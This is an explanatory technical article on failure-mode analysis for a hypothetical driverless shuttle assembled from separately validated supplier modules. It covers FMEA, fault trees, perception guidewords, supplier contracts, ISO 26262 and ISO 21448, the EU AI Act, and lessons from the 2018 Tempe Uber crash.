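# Failure-mode analysis of AI systems assembled from separately built and validated modules

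## What the analysis has to answer

Failure-mode analysis is a family of methods engineers use to list the ways a system's parts can fail, work out the effects on the whole system, and decide what to change. The methods were first used for weapons, aircraft and spacecraft, and carmakers adopted them later. Engineers now have to apply them to systems that contain artificial intelligence and that several companies build together. In such a system, a module is a part that one supplier or team builds and validates on its own. The integrator is the organisation that joins the modules and is responsible for the result.

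A hypothetical driverless shuttle carries passengers between a railway station and a hospital. One supplier sells the camera detector, a second the radar and a third the brake unit. The integrator's own team writes the planner, which chooses path and speed, and an outside company runs a remote service that can help a stranded vehicle. Each module comes with a report showing that it passed its tests. The detector's supplier tested it on the supplier's own images, the brake supplier measured stopping distances on a dry track, and the planning team ran its software in simulated traffic where every object's position was exact. None of these reports covers a case where the detector finds a pedestrian half a second late, in rain, and the brakes need all the remaining distance.

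A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 involved an assembled system of this kind. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber had installed its experimental driving system in a modified Volvo. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its own computer drove, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", as the Los Angeles Times (2018) quoted from the board's preliminary report. Uber relied on a human backup driver to intervene instead, but the system could not alert her. Uber explained that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver and that the two systems were not compatible at the time (Streetsblog California, 2019). Tests of the Volvo's emergency braking, however good the results, could not have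 shown how the car would perform with that function off.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers use the words "failure", "error" and "fault" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or presumed cause of the error. A cracked solder joint in the shuttle's radar is a fault. The wrong distance it leaves in the radar's memory is an error. When the radar sends that distance to the planner, the radar has failed. Many errors never cause a failure, because the software overwrites the bad value or a redundant part compensates for it.

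When the radar fails, the shuttle contains an error but has not yet failed. It fails if it then brakes too late, which depends on the camera, the planner and the brakes. Most of the integrator's work is tracing how a module's failure can lead to a failure of the vehicle.

Suppliers' documents differ on whether faults lead to errors or errors lead to faults. In the car industry's standard ISO 26262, a fault leads to an error, which leads to a failure, as *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) explains. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows a software vocabulary in which a fault is the manifestation of an error. An integrator who merges tables from several suppliers first has to check which order each table uses.

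Avižienis and colleagues also define failure by the system's intended function rather than its specification. A module can therefore meet its specification in full and still fail, in which case the fault is in the specification. A passed test report is evidence only that the module meets its specification, which the supplier may have written without knowing about the shuttle.

### Total, degraded and silent failure

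A failure mode is a way a module can stop doing what the rest of the system needs from it. Failure modes differ first in how much the module still delivers and in whether anyone can tell it has failed.

In a total failure, the module delivers nothing usable, as when the camera's interface software crashes and the images stop. In a degraded failure, the module still works, but with less range, accuracy, speed or coverage than specified. For example, a radar amplifier loses gain and the radar no longer detects distant cars. In a silent failure, the module delivers a wrong output with no sign that it is wrong, as when the camera detector reports an empty road while a person is standing on it.

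A degraded failure can turn into a silent one. If the weakened radar keeps reporting its full nominal range, the planner will treat the absence of distant echoes as a clear road.

Total failures are the easiest to notice, but Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, describe them as rather rare in camera sensors after decades of refinement in production. They write that intermittent failures and processing errors are less well controlled, and that faults on the analogue side of the sensor are hard for software to identify while the vehicle is running. A check that only detects whether images are still arriving therefore covers the smaller part of the problem.

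*From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a study of drivers who supervise automation, uses "silent" in the sense given above, for cases in which the system's picture of the road does not match the actual hazard and no warning follows. Avižienis and colleagues call this an "unsignaled failure" and reserve "silent failure" for a total failure, in which a system sends nothing at all.

### The two classical methods

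A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a table that the analyst fills in from the parts upwards. For each failure mode of each module, the analyst records the likely cause, the effects on the next level and on the whole system, the severity, the likelihood, and how somebody would notice the failure. One row for the shuttle might list a leak in one brake circuit, the longer stopping distance, a possible collision at a crossing, and the pressure sensor that raises a warning. The US armed forces described a procedure in 1949, NASA's contractors used variants of it by the early 1960s, and the car industry adopted it in the 1970s. The analyst usually considers one failure at a time and assumes that all inputs to the module have their normal values.

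In a fault tree, the analyst puts one unwanted event at the top, such as "the shuttle does not brake for a pedestrian", and works backward to the basic events that could cause it. An OR gate joins causes when any one is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. From the tree, the analyst can find the smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event. The analyst can also estimate the top event's probability by multiplying the probabilities of independent causes at each AND gate and adding probabilities at each OR gate, which is approximate and works only when they are small. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1962 for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile.

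Both methods were developed for parts whose correct behaviour an engineer can write down. A valve that does not open at its stated pressure has failed, and records from thousands of valves show how often that happens. Khlaaf argues that, because of this origin, neither method suits AI. In her account, hardware fails at random and at measurable rates, whereas software fails systematically because of its design, and a part-by-part analysis misses behaviour that emerges only in the whole system. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, see no reason to change the failure analysis itself. They argue that learned components have their own kinds of fault, in the training set for instance, but that these faults can only raise the rate of wrong outputs, and most software already fails by producing a wrong output for some input.

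The two positions are closer than they look. An analyst can enter "misses a pedestrian" in an FMEA for a learned detector as easily as for any other software. Likelihood is harder to fill in, because a detector's miss rate depends on the scenes the shuttle encounters and has little to do with age or wear. A catalogue of detector failure rates, like those for electronic parts, would have to include the street and weather for each rate. Khlaaf's point about emergent behaviour also holds for a table with one failure per row, but less so for a fault tree, which is designed to show combinations of failures.

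### Broken parts and functions that are not good enough

Two international standards cover different causes of dangerous behaviour in road vehicles. ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, including software bugs as well as hardware failures. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, where nothing is broken but the function as designed is not good enough for the situation. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the example of a sensor that cannot detect an obstacle in certain light.

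ISO 26262 starts from a description of what the system should do and assumes that this description is safe. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) give potholes as an example of the consequence in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*. If the description doesn't require the car to slow for a bad road surface, hitting a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, and the standard leads to no safety requirement about it. The Tempe crash is a similar case. The design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the NTSB passage quoted in WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. A search for broken parts would not have found this omission.

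Whether something broke doesn't determine how the failure looks to the rest of the system, so each kind of cause can produce each kind of failure. The table gives an example of each for the shuttle, using mechanisms from Possenti and colleagues and from Molloy and McDermid.

| Failure | Something is broken (ISO 26262) | Nothing is broken (ISO 21448) |
|---|---|---|
| Total | The camera's interface software crashes and images stop | Glare from a low sun leaves no usable image |
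| Degraded | The radar's amplifier loses gain and its range shrinks | Heavy rain shortens the distance at which the camera detector works |
| Silent | Vibration shifts the camera on its mount and every reported position is off | The detector classifies a pedestrian as a fixed object |

The remedy depends on which column the failure falls in. A second camera of the same type helps when the first one loses power, but glare from a low sun blinds both. To handle glare, the integrator needs a different kind of sensor, a better detector, or narrower operating conditions (the places, weather, speeds and traffic the system is designed for).

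Real cases can fall into both columns at once. Possenti and colleagues list a cracked lens that lets in moisture, where the crack and condensation together scatter light in ways that neither would alone. Werling and colleagues describe the safety work behind BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road in motorway traffic jams. They complain that the two standards overlap in some places and can leave gaps in responsibility in others. They argue that the division works tolerably as long as a driver supervises. For a lane-keeping aid, ISO 26262 covers the violent swerve that no driver could correct, and a simple limit on steering force deals with it. The driver handles gentle drifting, and a field test can show that it happens rarely enough, say once in 1,000 hours. The shuttle has no driver, so its detector has to be both free of dangerous faults and good enough at detecting,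 and the integrator has to cover both in one argument.

### Why anyone validates in parts

Despite these difficulties, an integrator cannot easily skip the module reports and test only the finished vehicle, partly for commercial reasons. Few shuttle builders could develop a radar, and a supplier that sells the same radar to many customers will test it once, for a use it has to guess at, and keep its source code and training data private. Molloy and McDermid add that clear performance expectations let suppliers make components at a reasonable price. But the integrator then relies on components it cannot inspect, and Avižienis and colleagues warn that off-the-shelf components may contain unknown faults and that their specifications may be incomplete or even wrong. A system made of distinct components is at least easier for a human assessor to understand, which is one reason Salay and colleagues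 advise against letting a single network do the whole driving task.

The other obstacle is the amount of testing that rare failures require. Demonstrating a low failure rate by driving the finished vehicle alone would take a large fleet and many years, a problem that Werling and colleagues call the "Approval Trap". They show with a small calculation how much testing in parts can save. A car has three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Allowing for the uncertainty in so small a sample, the estimated miss probabilities are

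p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002, p₃ = 3/1002.

The car fails to brake when at least two sensors miss. If the sensors fail independently, the probability of this is

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

or about one encounter in 90,000. To support the same figure by testing the car as a closed box, the team would need about 100,000 encounters without a single failure. Testing the sensors separately has cut the data by a factor of about 100.

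That reduction in testing depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume for a first analysis. Module tests cannot check this assumption. Suppose that darkness and rain together make all three sensors miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters. These shared failures alone would make the true failure probability roughly ten times the calculated one, yet a sample of 1,000 encounters would have about a 90% chance of containing none of them.

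### Why learned perception strains the scheme

A perception component turns sensor signals into a description of the surroundings, and today it usually learns this from data. Salay and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Spanfelner and others, point out that ISO 26262 assumes a full specification of each component, against which engineers can verify each step of the design. "Identify pedestrians" is a clear top-level requirement, but nobody can fully specify it at the next level down, because people recognise pedestrians partly from examples, not by a list of necessary and sufficient conditions. A learned detector also relies on examples, and the training set that stands in for its missing specification is necessarily incomplete. Engineers can still write partial rules, such as discarding any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall. That rule removes some false alarms but does not help when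 the detector misses a person in a wheelchair.

Without a complete specification, zero defects is not a usable target. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a car detect any pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most one metre along the road. No current perception system meets this requirement every time, and enough testing will always reveal violations. Under ISO 26262, engineers are expected to resolve each error they identify, but for a detector they would never finish. The integrator can instead ask for a low enough rate of misperceptions, meaning outputs that differ from what is there. Even this rate is an estimate from a finite sample, and Salay and colleagues note that dangerous situations are often rare in the data.

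The downstream planner cannot compensate for this because it has no other source to check the description against. It has to treat what it receives as "ground truth", as Molloy and McDermid put it, so even a planner with no defects can steer the shuttle into a pedestrian missing from its input.

The harm a misperception does depends on the traffic situation and on how the rest of the system uses the detector's output. Molloy and McDermid show a scene at a crossing in which a detector misses several pedestrians but finds the one most exposed to the traffic, so the car's behaviour is arguably still safe. They also show a Tesla that mistook the moon for an amber traffic light, an error that is harmless on an empty road but could cause a rear-end collision on a busy one. In Tempe, the Uber software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, and discarded the record of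 her movement with each change. At one point it predicted that she would travel along the turning lanes, not across the road. The unstable labels came from perception, but discarding the track was a design choice about how to use them. A detector's score on a set of labelled images does not reflect that choice, so the integrator also has to run the detector in closed loop, with the planner and the vehicle reacting to its output.

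The integrator's analysis follows from these difficulties. Its steps, with a return to earlier ones whenever a later one turns up something new, are these:

1. Fix the boundaries of the system and its modules, and write each supplier's guarantees and assumptions into a contract.
2. List how each module can fail, including the cases in which nothing is broken.
3. Trace those failures to accidents.
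4. Turn the safety target for the vehicle into a requirement on each learned component.
5. Validate the perception component inside the system that uses it.
6. Look for causes that can make several modules fail together.
7. Design degraded modes, in which the system does less and stays safe.
8. Show that the system detects a failure and changes mode in time.
9. Test the assembled system, and test it again after every change.

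## Setting the boundaries and writing down what each supplier assumes

The integrator first defines what belongs to the shuttle, where each module ends and what passes between modules. The shuttle's numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The shuttle drives at 8 m/s, about 29 km/h. Supplier A makes the camera detector, B makes the radar and C makes the brake unit. Company D runs the remote service. When the shuttle has stopped and cannot continue by itself, a person at the remote service looks at its camera images and tells it what to do.

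Half a second passes between a pedestrian coming within the detector's range and the brakes taking hold. The shuttle then slows at 4 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2a) = 8 × 0.5 + 8²/(2 × 4) = 4 + 8 = 12 m.

If the detector finds pedestrians at 15 m, the shuttle stops with 3 m to spare.

The integrator divides the half second among three organisations, allowing 0.2 s for the detector, 0.1 s for the planner and 0.2 s for the brakes. Suppose supplier A starts its clock when an image reaches its software, but the camera has already spent 0.1 s exposing and sending that image. Supplier A's test report is correct, yet nobody's allowance covers the extra 0.1 s, in which the shuttle travels another 0.8 m. So the boundary description has to include the event that starts the clock, as well as the plug and the message format.

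To set the boundary, the integrator also has to decide what D's staff may do. They have a part in braking if they can tell the shuttle to drive on past an object the planner stopped for, but not if they can only send a tow truck. When they tell the shuttle to drive on, they rely on the same camera images the detector uses. For the mobile network, the map and the people who clean the lens, the integrator either brings each inside the boundary and names someone responsible, or writes down what the shuttle needs from them.

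### Safety elements out of context

Supplier A designed its detector before it knew about the shuttle. ISO 26262 calls a module developed this way a "safety element out of context". *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from ZVEI, the German electrical manufacturers' association, describes the process for software. The supplier guesses what safety requirements a future vehicle will place on the module and develops the module to meet them. It gives each of these "assumed safety requirements" an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), a grade from A to D that sets how rigorous the development must be. It also lists "assumptions of use", the conditions the customer has to fulfil. The supplier puts both lists in a safety manual. Its safety case covers only the assumed requirements, and holds only if the customer meets every applicable assumption of use.

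Many of these assumptions come from the supplier's own failure analysis. ZVEI gives the example of software that locks a car's steering column. If the software receives a speed of zero while the car is moving, it locks the steering. Its developers can add a check that the speed message arrived complete and in sequence, but they cannot tell whether the sending unit measured the speed correctly. The analysis therefore results in a requirement that a different module supply a speed signal that meets ASIL D.

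The integrator then has to check the supplier's guesses against the real vehicle. ZVEI treats these steps as mandatory:

1. Compare the assumed safety requirements with those the integrator has derived for the vehicle.
2. Make sure that every assumption of use holds.
3. If either check fails, reject the module or add safety measures around it.
4. Meet any remaining requirements somewhere else in the system.
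5. Follow the safety manual, and justify every departure from it.

ZVEI warns that customers easily overlook this work, which can include tests that the manual leaves to them. When the standard was new, engineers from Audi, Infineon and other organisations wrote in *Safety Element out of Context* (Schneider, Brandstaetter and colleagues, 2012) that dividing requirements by assumption is inherently ambiguous, which makes it hard to allocate responsibility along the supply chain. If an assumption says only "suitable lighting", each company can believe that the other has dealt with it.

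### Contracts the integrator can check

A contract in assume-guarantee form reduces the ambiguity. It has two parts: what must be true of the module's inputs and use, and what the supplier promises if it is. If the assumptions fail, the supplier has promised nothing. Simplified contracts for the detector and the planner could look like this:

| Module | Assumptions | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Camera detector (supplier A) | Daylight of at least 1,000 lux; clean lens; camera 2 m above the road, with its tilt correct to 0.2°; speed at most 10 m/s | The detector reports every pedestrian in the shuttle's path within 15 m of the front bumper, within 0.2 s, with a distance error of at most 0.5 m |
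| Planner (integrator) | At all hours, a report of every pedestrian in the path within 15 m of the front bumper, within 0.2 s, with a distance error of at most 1 m; braking at 4 m/s² within 0.2 s of a command | Speed stays at or below 8 m/s; the braking command follows a report within 0.1 s; the shuttle stops short of anyone who was already in its path at 15 m |

A real contract would state a rate instead of "every pedestrian", and the integrator would have to validate that rate inside the shuttle. The absolute wording is enough to show how the check works.

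For the detector's guarantees to cover the planner's assumptions, two conditions must hold in every situation within the shuttle's operating conditions:

- the situation satisfies all of the detector's own assumptions;
- every output that the detector's guarantees allow in that situation satisfies the planner's assumptions.

The integrator identifies who makes each assumption true. A guarantee covers an assumption if it concerns the same quantity, measured from the same point, with limits at least as tight, and applies in every circumstance where the assumption must hold. The assumption about distance error is covered because supplier A promises an error of at most 0.5 m and the planner can tolerate 1 m. The speed assumption is also covered, since the planner keeps the shuttle at or below 8 m/s and supplier A allows 10 m/s. The integrator needs a workshop procedure to cover the camera's tilt,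 and a cleaning schedule or a dirt sensor to cover the lens.

The detector depends on the planner to limit the speed, and the planner depends on the detector to report pedestrians. This dependence is circular, but the argument is still sound if each module relies only on what the other did a moment earlier. The integrator shows that both contracts hold when the shuttle is standing still, and that if they have held up to any given moment, they also hold in the next.

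After the paper check, the integrator and supplier A should test the modules at the limits of their contracts, because tests under easier conditions don't show whether the contracts are compatible there. In simulation, the integrator feeds the planner the worst reports that supplier A's guarantees permit, such as a pedestrian at 14.5 m whom the detector places at 15 m, reported after the full 0.2 s. The shuttle should stop with about 2.5 m to spare. Supplier A gives the detector the worst inputs its assumptions allow: 1,000 lux, a tilt error of 0.2° and a speed of 10 m/s.

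### A mismatch between two modules that pass their tests

The line-by-line check reveals a mismatch in lighting assumptions. Supplier A guarantees detection to 15 m in daylight, while the planning team assumed 15 m at all hours. Each module can still pass every test in its own report, because supplier A tested by day and the planning team's simulation did not include the detector. But the shuttle runs until ten in the evening, well after dark in December.

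Supplier A's contract promises nothing about the dark, so the integrator does not even know how bad the detector is at night. Suppose a trial shows that it finds pedestrians only at 9 m. After the half-second delay the shuttle has 5 m left, and it reaches the pedestrian at

√(8² − 2 × 4 × 5) = √24 ≈ 4.9 m/s,

or about 18 km/h.

The integrator has several ways to close the gap, and each one changes another line in somebody's contract:

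- Supplier A extends its guarantee to darkness, which takes new data, new tests and perhaps a new detector.
- The shuttle drives more slowly at night. At 6 m/s it needs 3 + 4.5 = 7.5 m to stop, which fits within 9 m, but supplier A then has to guarantee the 9 m. One trial is not a guarantee.
- Supplier B's radar covers the dark hours. This works only if supplier B guarantees that the radar detects pedestrians, and not just cars.
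- The integrator restricts the shuttle to daylight.

The last option looks cheapest because no supplier has to improve anything, but it requires an onboard way to tell whether it is still daylight. A timetable is not enough, because a thunderstorm or an underpass can take the light below 1,000 lux at noon. The integrator might use the existing headlamp light sensor, and whether the detector's guarantee applies would then depend on that sensor's reading.

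### Assumptions that are easy to leave out

A supplier may never write down conditions, such as lighting, that were constant in its own laboratory. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* includes illustrative requirements for a module that decides whether a car is inside its permitted area. They are useful examples of what a contract has to specify.

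- Timing. In the illustrative set, the module must combine its sensor data at least ten times a second and react if one sensor sends nothing valid for more than 200 ms. The shuttle's planner needs to know the age of each report, because at 8 m/s a report that is 200 ms old is out by 1.6 m.
- Units and reference points. A speed of "8" is harmless in km/h and fatal in m/s. If supplier A measures distance from the camera and the camera sits 1 m behind the front bumper, a third of the shuttle's 3 m margin is gone.
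- Confidence scores. The paper has the car request a safe state within 100 ms when the module's score falls below 0.80. But a score of 0.80 need not mean that the module is right eight times in ten. The supplier has to state how it checked the scores against real errors, and on what data.
- Lighting. One of the requirements asks for at least 99% accuracy "under nominal day/night conditions". If a tenth of the test data comes from the night, a module can be wrong in 10% of night cases and still reach 99% overall. A contract should give separate figures for day and night.
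- Mounting. Many detectors estimate distance from the place where a person's feet meet the road. With a camera 2 m up, a tilt error of one degree can make someone at 15 m appear to be at 17.3 m.
- Retraining. Supplier A's evidence belongs to one version of the detector. A retrained version may be better on average and still give lower scores to the same pedestrians, so that the planner's old threshold discards them. The contract should name the version and oblige the supplier to announce changes.

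A supplier and an integrator can disagree about how a requirement counts errors without noticing. The requirement for 99% accuracy also allows at most one false classification in ten hours of continuous operation. The module produces a score at least five times a second, or at least 180,000 scores in ten hours. If each score counted as a classification, 99% accuracy would allow at least 1,800 errors, not one. The two limits are consistent only if they apply to different things, and the supplier could test against one while the integrator tests against the other.

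The set also has a gap between two of its limits. The module must keep its accuracy when the satellite position is out by up to 5 m, but the periodic check triggers a correction only above 10 m. A steady error of 7 m therefore falls outside the accuracy requirement without triggering the check. Another requirement covers drift of more than 3 m within 30 seconds, but a slower drift would not trigger it. The paper presents the set as a proof of concept, not a real product, but the gap shows why the integrator has to compare the requirements with each other, even when each one looks precise by itself.

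### Modules with no safety rating

The headlamp sensor that now determines when the shuttle may drive probably has no safety rating. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises and how well the people involved can control it. Higher-risk combinations get an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), while lower-risk ones are classed as "quality management" (QM), which means an ordinary, well-run development process is enough. Teams often leave QM modules out of the safety analysis.

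In the February 2026 paper that contains the illustrative requirements, Qualcomm engineers argue that this is a mistake. Their example is a car that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways, while the driver stays responsible. A perception module decides whether the car is on a permitted road. The car is on a similar road beside the motorway, but the module wrongly places it on the motorway. The car offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something.

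In their functional-safety analysis, the engineers rate this unintended activation as QM, reasoning that the driver is responsible for using the feature only where it is allowed. They then analyse the same scenario under ISO 21448, which does not require anything to be broken. The severity and controllability ratings are unchanged, but they are above zero, which the engineers take to require an assessment of the remaining risk. They did not measure that risk, but assume for the sake of discussion that it is too high and conclude that the car needs several different kinds of sensor to confirm where it is. The example shows that a QM module can lead to a collision with nothing broken, but not how often this happens.

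The argument is stronger for the shuttle, because the QM rating depended on the driver. The paper's rating table gives this hazard QM when controllability is moderate. If nobody can control the situation, the rating rises to ASIL A at the same severity and frequency, and to ASIL C if the situation also arises on most journeys. A supplier's QM label is therefore an assumption of use like any other, and an integrator who removes the driver violates it.

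ZVEI's guideline bars QM software from carrying out safety functions. Where QM software shares a computer with rated software, the guideline also calls for evidence that it cannot overwrite the other software's memory, delay its execution or corrupt its messages. The headlamp sensor's software could pass all of these checks and still report daylight at dusk, so the integrator needs a wider test for what to include. A module belongs inside the boundary, and needs its own contract, if any line in any contract depends on its output being right. No contract depends on the output of the screen that shows passengers the next stop, so evidence of non-interference is enough for it.

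### What the law asks of component suppliers

In the European Union, the closest thing to a legal duty on suppliers to disclose their assumptions is Article 25(4) of the AI Act. It requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk AI system and any company that supplies a model, component, tool or service for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The policy institute CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that a provider that relies on other companies' inputs could not otherwise meet its own obligations. Suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

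The second paragraph of the consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page also contains a duty to inform others about "known limitations and failure modes", which is the information an integrator wants. The duty applies only when one company has put an AI system on the market and another replaces it as the provider, for example by modifying the system substantially or giving it a new, high-risk purpose. The original provider must then inform the new one, unless it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. An ordinary component supplier is covered only by the written agreement, and what that contains depends partly on what the customer knows to ask for.

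None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules on high-risk systems, including Article 25. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The same regulation made breaches of both paragraphs subject to fines.

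The postponement hardly matters for the shuttle, because road vehicles fall under Section B of Annex I. Only a few articles of the Act apply directly to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Article 25 is not one of them. According to the regulation's recitals, the laws for each sector will eventually adopt requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, which cover matters such as risk management and data quality. The written agreement with suppliers falls outside that range, so vehicle law may never include it. The shuttle is instead subject to type-approval rules that the European Union (2026) amended, under which approval authorities or their technical services assess the automated driving system of a fully automated vehicle against technical specifications. Supplier A could still come under Article 25 if it sold its detector to a maker of medical devices, which are in Section A. Company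 D's service needs a separate check, because Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic.

ISO 26262 binds suppliers mainly because most purchase contracts for automotive electronics require it. As ZVEI points out, it is not an EU regulation, and a carmaker can obtain vehicle approval without it. The shuttle's integrator likewise has to use the purchase contract to require the supplier to disclose all its assumptions and known failure modes, allow access for testing, and give notice before any retraining.

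## Listing how each module can fail

Once the contracts are written, the integrator takes the modules one at a time and lists how each could fail to deliver what the shuttle needs from it. In the FMEA table below, "local effect" means the change in the module's own output, and "detection" means detection while driving. A last column adds what the shuttle should then do.

| Function | Failure mode | Local effect | System effect | Means of detection | Response |
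|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detector: report pedestrians within 15 m | Camera dead | No reports | The planner has no information about people ahead | No report for 200 ms | Brake to a stop and send a technician |
| Same | Glare halves the range | Pedestrians appear in the reports only from 7.5 m | The shuttle brakes too late and hits a pedestrian at 6 m/s | Share of overexposed pixels | Slow to 5 m/s |
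| Same | Misses a pedestrian with high confidence | The report shows an empty path and looks normal | The shuttle hits the pedestrian at 8 m/s | None in the camera; the radar, if it detects people | None unless another module reports the person |
| Radar: report the distance to objects ahead | Output 400 ms late | Objects appear where they were 0.4 s earlier | If only the radar detects the person, the shuttle hits them at 1.3 m/s | Age of the report, from its time stamp | Discard old reports and slow down |

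The speeds come from the stopping calculation in the previous section. With glare, the shuttle travels 4 m of the available 7.5 m before the brakes take hold, and reaches the pedestrian at √(8² − 2 × 4 × 3.5) = 6 m/s. From 5 m/s, it would stop in about 5.6 m. The radar row assumes that the radar also detects people from 15 m and normally has the same time allowance as the camera. An extra 0.4 s then adds 3.2 m to the stopping distance, slightly more than the shuttle's 3 m margin.

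Filling in the table exposes problems that no module report mentions. The remote service cannot cover for a dead camera, because its staff see the road through that same camera. The time stamp reveals a late radar report only if the radar applies it when it measures. If the radar applies it when it sends the report, a late report looks fresh and the failure is silent. The pedestrian row stays incomplete until supplier B gives the guarantee about detecting people that is already needed to close the night-time gap.

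A row should also give the duration of the failure. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car that approaches a stopped vehicle and uses a tracker to remember objects between images. The car is unaffected if the detector misses the vehicle in one image, but the tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. The tracker can't help with a pedestrian the detector has never found.

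### Guidewords for finding failure modes

An analyst who starts with a blank table tends to list the failures that come to mind first. Guidewords are short prompts that widen the search. They come from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method the chemical industry developed for flows through pipes. The analyst combines each word with a property of the flow to get failures such as no flow, less pressure, a valve that opens late, or a substance other than the intended one. By the same method, the shuttle's radar might report no distance, too short a distance, a distance that arrives late, or the distance to a different object.

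Engineers adapted the method to software in the 1990s with a smaller set of words, on the assumption that the data passing between parts was simple, such as a single number. Molloy and McDermid considered camera images too rich for that. They returned to the original words and gave them meanings that suit a description of a scene:

| Guideword | Meaning for perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No or not | A relevant element is missing | The detector misses a pedestrian |
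| More | Several irrelevant elements appear | A system for finding taxiway lines also picks up joints in the concrete |
| Less | Several relevant elements are missing | The detector reports two people from a group of five |
| As well as | An element appears that is not there | A Tesla displays a cloud formation as a crossing truck |
| Part of | The description leaves out an element of the scene | A pedestrian half hidden behind another is missing |
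| Other than / instead | The classification is wrong | The detector labels a pedestrian as a fixed object |
| Reverse | A value has the wrong sign | A pedestrian coming closer appears to be moving away |
| Early | An element appears sooner than safety requires | The shuttle brakes for someone still far from the road |
| Late | An element appears too late for a safe reaction | The detector first reports a pedestrian at 9 m |
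| Intermittent | An element comes and goes, or its class keeps changing | A cyclist appears in every third image |

They dropped "before" and "after" because they were interested in what the scene description contains, not the order in which the sensors found it. "Reverse" originally meant a flow in the wrong direction, which makes no sense between a sensor and a computer, so they used it for a change of sign. They added "intermittent" because of malfunctions in real vehicles. An analyst could treat it as a special case of "no", but a separate word makes it harder to overlook. They use the Tempe crash as an example of "intermittent", because the Uber software's labels kept changing, and of "late", because by their account the software identified the pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact.

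Molloy and McDermid acknowledge that several of the words overlap. They suggest that experience may reduce "no", "more", "less", "as well as" and "part of" to false positives and false negatives, though "more" and "less" remain useful for counting errors.

### The words applied to lane keeping

Molloy and McDermid tested the approach on an automated lane-keeping system, which holds a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. They divided the system into functions, such as recognising lane markings or estimating the curve of the road. For each function they worked through the suitable guidewords and considered the effect on motorways, main roads and town streets. Some of their results were:

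- "As well as", for the drivable area: on a motorway the car may drive on the hard shoulder. In town the same error can take it into a cycle lane or onto the pavement.
- "Less", for the predicted curvature: the car doesn't slow enough for the bend and reaches its limit for sideways acceleration.
- "More", for the predicted curvature: the car slows too much. On a motorway another vehicle may cut into the gap in front of it.
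- "Reverse", for the radar's distance to the vehicle ahead: that vehicle would have to be behind the car or inside it. The system should recognise such a value as impossible and reject it. They mention a medical device that caused two deaths partly because it did not respond to impossible values.

They also found that the effect of a failure can depend on what the car is doing. Underestimating relative speed, for example, has a different effect when the car is pulling away than when it is holding its speed, so they propose another column for the operating mode. The shuttle's table needs this column too, since a failed camera is harmless at the station with the doors open.

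Molloy and McDermid point out that similar malfunctions do reach vehicles on the road, even though competent designers might be expected to find such problems without guidewords. That is a good reason to search more carefully, but they did not compare their guidewords with another method, so it remains unclear how much the guidewords add. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guideline from the German car industry's association, notes that HAZOP is also poor at finding risks that arise from the interaction of components. Fault trees are better suited to those.

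### A column for the triggering condition

In a hardware FMEA, the cause of a failure is usually a change in the part, such as a worn seal. When the detector misses a pedestrian, its software may be the same as when it found the previous one. The scene has changed, so the table needs a column for scene conditions.

The ISO 21448 term for such a situation is "triggering condition". Patel and Jung (2026) describe it in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), Clause 7 of the standard requires engineers to identify and analyse these conditions and the functional gaps they expose.

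*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) traces how a weakness can lead to an accident. Suppose a network's training data lacks a new type of stop sign. The weakness has no effect until such a sign appears, which is the triggering condition. The network then fails to recognise the sign, and the car may drive on. But if the network mistakes it for another sign that also requires stopping, the car stops and no hazard arises.

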